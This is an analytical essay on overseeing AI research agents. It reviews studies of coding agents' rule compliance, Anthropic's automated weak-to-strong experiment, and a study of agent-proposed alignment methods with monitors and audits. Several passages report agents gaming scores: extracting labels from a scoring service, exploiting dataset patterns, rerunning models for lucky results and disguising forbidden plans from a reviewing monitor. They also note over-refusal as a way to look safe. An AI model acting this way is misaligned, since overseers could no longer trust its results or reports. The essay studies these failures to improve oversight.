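The ten rules are instructions in a prompt, and nobody seems to have measured how often research agents follow them. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, which read files of similar instructions at the start of each session.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instruction files of real software projects with the code that agents later contributed. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, agents followed 54% every time and 37% never. Many instructions were tested on three or fewer contributions, but the split remained when the researchers excluded those with the fewest. An overseer who finds that agents obey a few rules therefore knows little about whether they obey the others. Agents complied least with rules about the development process, at 34% on average. That result is tentative but concerning for research,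 where most of the rules are about process.

The wording of a rule also affects how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to put a specific comment in every function they wrote or changed. Claude Opus 5 did so throughout 78% of sessions when the rule was a direct order, and 64% when it began with "If you add or modify". For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, compliance fell from 72% with the direct order to 17% with a version beginning "Never". Two models with downloadable weights complied in less than 21% of sessions under every wording. Three of the ten Zuse rules begin with "never", so it may be worth rephrasing them as things to do, although Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each type.

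In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) found that an agent became less likely to obey a rule about code comments as it wrote more code in a session. With each additional function, the odds that it would follow the rule fell by about 5.6% on average. The length of the instruction file, between 25 and 500 lines, had no detectable effect, and neither did the rule's position in the file. McMillan noticed the decline only while analyzing the data, and much of it came within the first few functions, so it can't be extrapolated to a 20-hour run. It does suggest that a rule the agent followed at the start of the night needs checking again at the end.

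Agents are worst at following rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the policies of open-source projects. The agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never obeyed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. In most runs they hadn't opened the policy file. But even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, one agent refused only 10% of the time and the other three never did.

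### Which rules to hand over to software

Software can enforce some rules better than written instructions can. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converted written instructions into programs that block forbidden commands and report violations in the code so that the agent can correct them. On 300 coding tasks, compliance was 88% with these programs, 67% with the written instructions alone, and 50% when a language model reviewed the work for violations.

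Rule 2 is the obvious one to treat this way. The overseer can keep the evaluation code and held-out data where the agent can't access them, and run the final evaluation separately. A script could also look up every citation (rule 3) or reject a commit whose report entry has an empty field (rule 9). Zimmer and colleagues point out that coding agents already support automatic checks after an edit or an experiment.

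Rule 6 looks just as mechanical but is harder to enforce. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) explains that a harmless engineering edit, such as a new file path, goes through the same channel as an edit that changes the science. An agent might reduce the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, just to fit the model into memory, but this can also change how the model learns. Software can enforce "one variable" only if the overseer has declared beforehand which settings belong to the experiment.

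The fairness of a comparison is even harder to check automatically. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting integrity violations by research agents, has a category for tests that an agent sets up to favor its conclusion, including through the choice of baseline. In the optimizer study, the weak baseline came with the benchmark code, and the agent broke no rule by using it. A file check would have found nothing wrong, but a researcher who knew that weight decay was standard could have asked why it was missing.

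## Nine agents working toward one score

The Zuse framework gives an agent ten rules and a researcher-approved plan. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that gave agents far fewer instructions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one open problem for several days and measured progress with a single score. The agents scored far higher than two of the researchers had, but they also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

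### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and this stops working once people can no longer tell. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem in advance by replacing the human judge with a small model. This weak teacher labels examples, getting many wrong, and the researchers then train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels. The student would learn the mistakes too if it merely imitated its teacher, but it can end up better than its teacher because it already knows a lot from its original training and may need the labels only to make clear what the task is.

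In their tests at OpenAI, a GPT-4 model taught by a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on standard language tasks. It closed nearly 80% when the training was adjusted to encourage the student to be confident in its own predictions. The results were particularly poor for predicting which chat replies people prefer, which is the kind of task Wen and colleagues gave their agents.

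Both teams measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on the same test. "Method" refers to the strong student after the weak teacher has trained it with the method the researchers are testing. The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels, and its score is the best result one could reasonably expect.

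Suppose the weak teacher labels 60% of the test examples correctly and the fully supervised student 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, which is the share of the gap recovered, not the student's accuracy. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. The change is larger when the gap is smaller, so modest luck on the test can then noticeably change the score.

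### Sandboxes, a forum and a scoring service

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, partly because each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the model has to pick which of two chat replies people preferred. In two other tasks, which the researchers reserved for later, it has to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code is correct. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and another that is harder or comes from a different source.

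Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which held code for training models and the researchers' versions of earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded copies of their code to a common store. The researchers kept these records outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. They followed the work on a dashboard.

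They also removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

The instructions consisted mostly of a different starting direction for each agent. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without any labels. The agents decided for themselves what to try, when to run a test that needed little compute and when to train a model.

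### The score, and why the contest was uneven

Before the agents started, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. The best of them reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work. This work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

These figures don't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person. The two authors were producing a baseline, so they tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the authors' code to start from. At eight hours a day, two people would work 112 hours over seven days, about a seventh of what the agents had. And 0.97 is the best result from nine agents that could submit as often as they liked, so it is probably partly due to luck, as the highest of many noisy scores usually is.

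Luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference, though. In the example above, going from 0.23 to 0.97 means nearly 15 more correct answers in every hundred. The methods also look reasonable. Several estimate which of the teacher's labels are unreliable, often by using what the strong model already knows.

One of the simplest methods, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. One of the four baseline methods was training on the confident labels alone, so the people who set the human baseline seem to have left some fairly simple improvements untried.

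A more elaborate method, which scored 0.78, has the strong model judge each example under several differently worded prompts. It uses these judgments to estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, trains the student on corrected labels, and then uses the trained student to help correct the labels again. Another method scored 0.93, partly by making small random changes to the student's weights and moving toward those that made its choices more confident and more consistent when the order of the two replies was swapped. That step needs no labels, because the student should prefer the same reply in either order.

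Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers had also worried that the agents would keep adding tricks that worked only on this dataset. The methods became more complicated at first, but later the score kept rising while the methods' complexity hardly changed. The agents often ran ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and dropped the parts that contributed nothing. The researchers say that understanding and checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

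Anthropic suggests that running many quick experiments might make up for a lack of "taste", a sense of which directions are promising, which Schwartz found missing in Claude. That seems plausible when testing an idea takes two hours and produces a score. Schwartz's project had no such score, so the agent could have tried variations for weeks without discovering that its central formula described the wrong system.

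### Giving each agent a different place to start

Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. To compare the teams, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles (combining several models) and self-training (teaching a model with its own predictions). They then measured how widely the agents were spread across the families by calculating the Shannon entropy of their distribution, which ranges from 0 bits if all nine agents work in the same family to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works in a different one.

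The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, probably because they were copies of one model with the same information, so the same ideas looked promising to all of them. The agents with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score, although the undirected team still reached almost three times the human baseline.

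An overseer can apply this by writing one sentence per agent, without knowing which direction will work. But the evidence comes from one team of each kind on one task, and the nine agents in a team read one another's findings, so they aren't nine independent trials. The benefit may also depend on the problem or the model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up study, found no link between breadth of ideas and score, and no gain from directions written by human researchers.

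### What the development logs add

The remaining management advice comes only from development logs. Wen and colleagues noticed the same patterns over many runs while building the system, but did not test them at full scale.

**Agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none.** The researchers had tried making each agent propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model in full, analyze the results and start again, a sequence that resembles the Zuse loop. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the agent still had to go through planning and a full training run. Without prescribed steps, agents tended to test the assumption first in a small experiment and train in full only if it held. The finding concerns a fixed order of work, so it is little evidence against other kinds of rules, such as a ban on changing the evaluation.

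**Detailed ideas prepared in advance did worse than vague directions.** Claude had written these ideas, so we can't conclude from this comparison how an expert's detailed ideas would have done. Even in a large pool, many of the ideas used the same few approaches, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only reduced the problem. Many ideas also sounded well founded but failed in practice. An agent with a vague direction can drop such an idea after the first bad result, whereas an agent assigned the idea keeps using computing time on it.

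**Agents chose their next experiment better than a score-based search did.** Evolutionary search keeps a pool of ideas, selects some by score and varies those. It can keep the pool diverse, but it uses no information about an idea except its result. If training breaks down because the steps are too large, the idea gets a very bad score, and the search may abandon a whole line of work. An agent can read the training log, reduce the step size and run the experiment again. The Zuse agent did much the same when it took a perplexity of 437 as a sign of a bug.

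**Shared findings worked best as local files.** Wen and colleagues tried a remote database with keyword search, a remote service with more flexible search, and a full local copy of all findings in every sandbox. With the remote service, the agents still typed short keyword-like queries, so they found only what they already knew to look for. With local files, they could browse and find results they would not have searched for. Sharing itself probably helps too. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their own system, the score fell by about six percentage points, though they ran each version only once.

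### Raising the score without solving the problem

The researchers put a lot of work into making the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. They also collected solutions from several language models, to avoid depending on any one model's style. But an agent learned to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and work out which groups contained more correct ones.

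Another agent wrote tests for the code and ran them. That is a good way to check whether a program works, but it uses neither the weak teacher nor the strong student's own knowledge, so it doesn't help answer how the student can learn from the teacher. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to always choose it.

Agents also exploited the scoring service. Every example in these tasks has only two possible labels, so an agent that changes only one prediction can tell from the new score which label is correct. Agents used this method to get the answers to the five examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds and used the best-scoring version to train the next generation of models. It repeated this process, and each round selected for luck on the test as well as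 quality.

The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A list of forbidden tricks is therefore likely to be incomplete, however carefully an overseer writes it.

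Testing on unfamiliar data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. A held-out test catches memorized answers, like the verse numbers in Codex's program. But high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the second test set, which was harder or came from a different source, presumably because it contained the same patterns. To catch such a shortcut, someone has to examine how the method works and whether it addresses the problem.

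Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, and the gaming does not invalidate the results. This is fairly convincing for methods that ignore the teacher, because anyone who reads the code can see that they do. Selecting lucky seeds is harder to distinguish from honest work, because trying several seeds is normal practice. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game, but the agents could score their methods without limit there too. Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited scoring made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods, so their result has the same weakness as the Zuse optimizer study. Burns and colleagues had also compared their methods with the correct labels many times, but throughout the project they held back their largest model and about half of the language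 tasks. Choosing methods on the test set probably made the 0.97 somewhat too high, though nobody can tell by how much from the chat task alone.

People proposed research directions for the experiment, but they also chose a problem with a usable score, built the datasets, closed off the shortcuts they could think of and decided which results to throw out. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", which leaves out the rest of this work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a better description. It cites the experiment as an early stage of automation, in which agents optimize a metric while people judge whether the agents are gaming it and whether the results will hold elsewhere. People have to make both judgments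 without a score.

### Other tasks and a production model

It is fairer to test the methods on tasks the agents had not been optimizing for. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves, such as adding or removing a component.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is still twice the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on coding it made the student worse than its teacher. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, which are much weaker for code. An overseer who saw only the chat scores would have had no reason to expect such different results.

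The 0.94 score in mathematics is the best evidence that the agents had found something real, because it is hard to see how luck on the chat test could have raised it. But it still covers only the same pair of small models. Wen and colleagues warn that an idea's success or failure on small models may not carry over to large ones. For example, methods based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed in the experiment because the models were too limited, but they might work on more capable ones.

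The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a set of judgments about which chat replies were more helpful. The best version improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method requires the untrained model to clearly favor one of the two replies, and on this data it barely did. Wen and colleagues suspect their prompt was too simple because it made the model answer with a single letter, A or B. They had not tried letting it reason first.

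According to the technical report, the method that failed in production was the method of corrected labels, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead calls the failed method the "winning method", and Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs on a production model. Still, the trial shows that an overseer can't assume a large gain on small models will carry over to a large one, even when the idea behind the method makes sense. For future experiments, Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets from different fields while they work, then testing their methods on entirely new datasets.

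## Reviewing 1,601 methods proposed by agents

In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents proposed 1,601 methods for correcting bad behavior in language models. The study used several benchmarks and fresh tests, as Wen and colleagues had recommended. Reading every method at an hour each would take a person 40 working weeks, and retraining every model would take about 800 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers therefore had software do most of the checking and had the agents leave a record that a person could read.

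The study covers ten "alignment failures", which are ways a model departs from what its developers intend, such as deceiving users. The agents tried to fix them in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent started a new session for every method and kept a file of what it had tried.

### From literature survey to audit

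Before the search begins, four other agents survey the literature. They write an entry for each published method with the steps and settings needed to reproduce it, and note when it is unlikely to help. The main agents read this survey and a briefing that defines the failure, lists the benchmarks and sets the rules. They are not allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from a larger model.

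An agent then chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before training anything. The paper explains why the method should work, cites at least five earlier works, and gives the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes this text and later publishes it beside the score, so the agent cannot adjust its explanation to fit the result, which the Zuse framework's agent could do. However, the search as a whole is not fixed in advance, because an agent writes its fiftieth paper after seeing 49 scores.

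Two monitors (models that check another model's work) review the method next. One checks the code for rule violations. The other compares the code with the paper, and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce it. In the spam example, this second monitor might have detected that the agent also filtered the test messages, if the paper had said the filter applied only to training data. Approval covers only one version of the code, so any edit requires a new review.

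After training, the agent hands the model to a separate evaluator, which returns only scores. It is much harder to extract correct labels the way Wen's agents did when the agent has to submit a whole model instead of predictions and never sees the questions.

The evaluator also runs a held-out benchmark, which is stored under a user account that the agents cannot read. It tests the same kind of misbehavior in a different setting. For example, in the held-out test for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), the model uses tools.

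The last step is an audit with Petri, an open-source tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also serves as the judge, rating the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

### Results on ten failures

The study scores each benchmark much as Wen's experiment did, except that the gap runs from the untrained model to a perfect score:

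share closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying the *n* shares together and taking the *n*th root. If a method closes 90%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent has to improve on every benchmark to score above 0.

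This requirement seems to matter. When the researchers scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, first version) gives the best scores for all ten failures. The last column does not account for a check on the model's other abilities, which some of the human ideas failed.

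| Failure | What the model does | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
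| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% | 12% |

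On the held-out benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, the same methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The agents had not optimized for any of these tests, so the improvements are probably real, though the scores in the table are likely somewhat too high.

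### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

Each score in the agents' column is the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best biases the score upward, and a simple model can roughly estimate the bias.

Suppose 150 methods all have the same true score *μ*, and each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *σ*. The probability that one score falls below *μ* + *zσ* is Φ(*z*), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z*. The probability that all 150 do is Φ(*z*)¹⁵⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954, which gives *z* ≈ 2.60. So the highest score has a 50% chance of being more than about 2.6 standard errors above *μ*. On average it is slightly further above *μ*, by about 2.65 standard errors, because very high maximums pull the average up.

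For example, an untrained model might get 50% right on a benchmark of 200 questions, about the average size in this study, and every method might raise that to 70%, which closes 40% of the gap. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is 6.5% of the gap. The best of 150 methods will appear to close about 57% of the gap, although none is better than the others. Averaging over four such benchmarks halves the standard error, but the best method still appears to close about 49%.

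The bias in the study is probably smaller than this. The methods differ in quality, so a winner leads partly because it is better. All the methods are also tested on the same questions, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which method wins.

Testing the winner on new questions removes the bias. The error on the new test is unrelated to why that method won, so it averages zero and the expected score is the true 40%. This works only if nobody uses the new test to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues took the top three methods for each failure and picked the one with the best held-out score. With three equally good methods, the best held-out score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high. They therefore treat the held-out benchmark as validation data and use Petri, which they did not use to select anything, as the final test.

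Audits suggest that the top-ranked methods made models little safer than methods further down the ranking did. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, compared with 5.4 for a method near the middle of the ranking and 5.7 for the winner. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. This could be because the top methods scored well partly by luck, or because there is a limit to how safe such small models can become. The researchers leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of these two failures.

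A fresh test also does nothing about errors that all the methods share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that errors in agents' results are correlated because the agents share weights, training data and methods. In this study, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used one technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so their successes are not independent evidence. The agents, monitors, auditor and judge were also all Claude models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

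### Reruns and disguised plans

An agent can deliberately exploit selection bias by submitting the same model repeatedly. This was the most common form of cheating in the study. The best of ten independent scores for one model is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors too high.

After the runs, the researchers had another monitor look for cheating by reading the full trace of every method, including the agent's reasoning. The traces were too long to read at once, so the monitor split them into chunks and rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A single chunk rated 4 or 5 was enough to flag the trace. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread each flagged trace in full.

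This process identified 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun a model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing monitor (some cases fell into two categories). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, as a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became the reported method.

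The true rate could be higher, because the monitor depends heavily on agents writing down what they intend. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how many attempts the monitor missed.

People can miss these reruns too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. After one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused. The team had also copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were trying to do. One copy answered that it was submitting different settings as "independent draws" because only its best score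 would count. That agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

In another Arcadia run, the researchers noticed the resubmissions and told the agents to try something new. The agents made slightly larger edits, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. They were still following their original instructions to maximize the score. Changing the scoring would probably have been more effective, for instance by averaging repeated scores for the same work instead of keeping the best.

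The Arcadia team also found that agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. Chen's short papers should help, since each has to make sense without the rest of the run. But the methods themselves also became more complex over time for every failure. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones were hardly better, if at all, so a reviewer has little reason to prefer them.

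### What the capability check could miss

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the evaluator gave each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It disqualified a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model's score.

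That rule is lenient. If a model follows 70% of the 200 prompts correctly, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the confidence interval extends about 6.4 points each way. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the score falls by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points across the three tests.

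The winning methods all passed and mostly left general knowledge intact, but the method for each of the ten failures made instruction-following worse. Instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The method for reward hacking also lowered math scores by 10 points.

Noise alone is unlikely to have lowered instruction-following in all ten comparisons, even though some of them share an untrained model. A standard test of the difference between two scores would also have been stricter than comparing intervals. Its threshold here would be around 9 or 10 points, so several of these methods would probably have failed it. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be better still, because both answered the same 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the methods preserved general capability, but changed this to "largely preserving"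 in the current version.

The check also covers only abilities that somebody thought to test. When the researchers ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, they used Petri to score ten kinds of harm. They expected refusing more requests to be the easiest way to look safe, so they added a check for refusals of harmless requests. The top submission scored 48 but failed this check, and the best one that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 submissions they rejected, 69 refused too much.

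Selection bias also affects checks like this one. The winning submission barely passed the refusal check, and so did the winner of a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model. If the check is noisy and refusing more raises the score, the highest-scoring method that passes is likely to have passed by luck. The overseer should therefore repeat both the refusal check and the main test on the winner.

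The study also includes a trial on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but in this trial the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is again the best of many results. It also covers only the ten failures the audit measured.

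### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in writing. The research team then implemented each method, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

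The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures. They overtook it after 6.4 hours on average, or 8.6 hours counting only the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check.

But the human researchers never saw a score, so they could not correct anything. This may have mattered for the deception failure, where the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The human author described the proposed settings as starting values to tune, but nobody tuned them, while the agents had about 150 attempts.

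Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it is. It compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the researchers, but the agents' figure averages the best method from several runs, while the researchers' figure averages all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, 14 points less than the agents' 82%. Part of that gap may be selection bias, since the best of six equally good ideas is expected to score only about 1.3 standard errors too high. Luck cannot plausibly explain the result for jailbreaks, where the scores were 67% and 10%.

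Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, excluding graphics processors. Finding out whether people or agents are better at the research itself would require giving people the same scores and time to respond to them.

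### Runs that started from a human idea

The researchers also tested whether the human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 new runs, each from one human idea, and another 30 on the same failures without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if, after a fair trial, something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

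A separate test on jailbreaks compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. One kind had no human idea, one shared a single human idea, and one had a different human idea for each of its five agents. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the noise. Teams with five ideas began with more varied methods (1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one), but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams soon settled on much the same approach.

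This is decent evidence that a single idea, written before any results are in, adds little when agents can test well over a hundred methods against a score. It also suggests that an overseer has to do more than assign different starting points to keep the agents' work varied. Wen's agents did benefit from different directions, but those directions were vague, and the agents worked on another problem without a prepared survey of the literature.

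We can learn much less from the experiment about human direction in general. Both groups of agents read a survey of published research, so even the runs that weren't given a human idea drew on many human ideas. People also chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules for every run. The experiment didn't test looking at the results halfway through and redirecting the agents, which is how Schwartz made his most important contribution.

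### Removing parts of the process

Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and reran the search on sycophancy to see which parts mattered. The full system closed 23.3% of the gap within 150 methods. Without the forum, it closed 17.1%. With neither internet access nor a literature survey, it closed 20.7%, but with a survey prepared in advance and still no internet, it closed 29.4%.

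Each number comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a setup, the results varied by more than the differences between setups. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the forum and the survey are valuable. Cutting off the internet also improved the system by six points, about as much as losing the forum hurt it. The researchers call the ordering suggestive and say that separating the effects of the parts would take many more runs. They did not compare the system with and without the frozen papers or the monitors, so the study doesn't show how much either contributed.

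## A biology lab finds a right answer from a wrong method

Chen and colleagues had a monitor compare each agent's code with the agent's description of its method. Most laboratories have no such monitor, and a scientist who gets a plausible number from an agent may never learn how the agent got it. Passi and Singh study this problem in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They describe a computational biology laboratory they observed in late 2025, and they use pseudonyms for its members. To test agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the laboratory turns pieces of its ordinary work into repeatable tasks, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and examines their outputs and traces.

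### One fly in place of the group

In one task, fruit flies moved around while a small light turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of the video. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average each of the two figures across the group.

The agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, so it would have passed, but Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the team reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly and used data from a single fly with many labels for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

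A made-up example shows how this can happen. Each video has a different set of five flies, speeds are in millimeters per second, and the test accepts any answer within 0.5 of the correct one.

| | Video 1: off | Video 1: on | Video 1: difference | Video 2: off | Video 2: on | Video 2: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Fly B | 8.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
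| Fly C | 10.2 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Fly D | 11.8 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| Fly E | 14.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| Group average | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose the agent uses fly C both times. In the first video it reports 10.2, 14.9 and 4.7, and all three numbers pass. In the second it reports a difference of 0.5 and concludes that the light has almost no effect, although the other four flies sped up by at least 5. The agent was lucky in the first video, since no other fly's numbers would have passed.

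The shortcut also hides the uncertainty. In the first video the differences range from 2.0 to 9.0, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the standard error of the average is 2.7/√5, or about 1.2. If the agent copies one fly five times, the standard deviation is zero, so the result looks certain even though it comes from one animal.

Testing on more data would probably expose this. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with similar fly tasks. In several of them, the agent develops its program on 3 videos and the researchers then run it on 44. A full pass requires acceptable results on at least 95% of the 44, and a one-fly shortcut would almost certainly fail. But this kind of test needs a trusted answer for every video, which a scientist measuring something new doesn't have.

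### Why science needs the method as well

Passi and Singh define a method as an agreed way of doing a task that lets other people trust, reproduce or contest the result. They contrast it with an agent's "working", whatever steps the agent took to finish. The working may follow a valid method, but nobody can tell from the answer alone.

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the method is the main reason to believe a result. In the first video, the correct procedure gives 5.0, which depends on how all five flies behaved. The shortcut would have given 4.7 whatever the other four flies did, so its answer is evidence only about fly C.

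A reference answer can be wrong too. Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents kept failing on particular experiments, and found that the scientists' reference solution had flipped the coordinates. In the definitions of some measurements, they also found errors that several rounds of peer review had missed. So whether an agent's answer matches the reference isn't enough to judge its method, and someone has to examine both the agent's procedure and the one used to produce the reference.

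Agents don't have to copy the laboratory's habits. When Horstmann and colleagues removed a scientist's preferred algorithm from one prompt, the agents tried a wider range of approaches, including machine learning. They still need to average each fly first, because the question is about the group and can't be answered by ignoring most of it.

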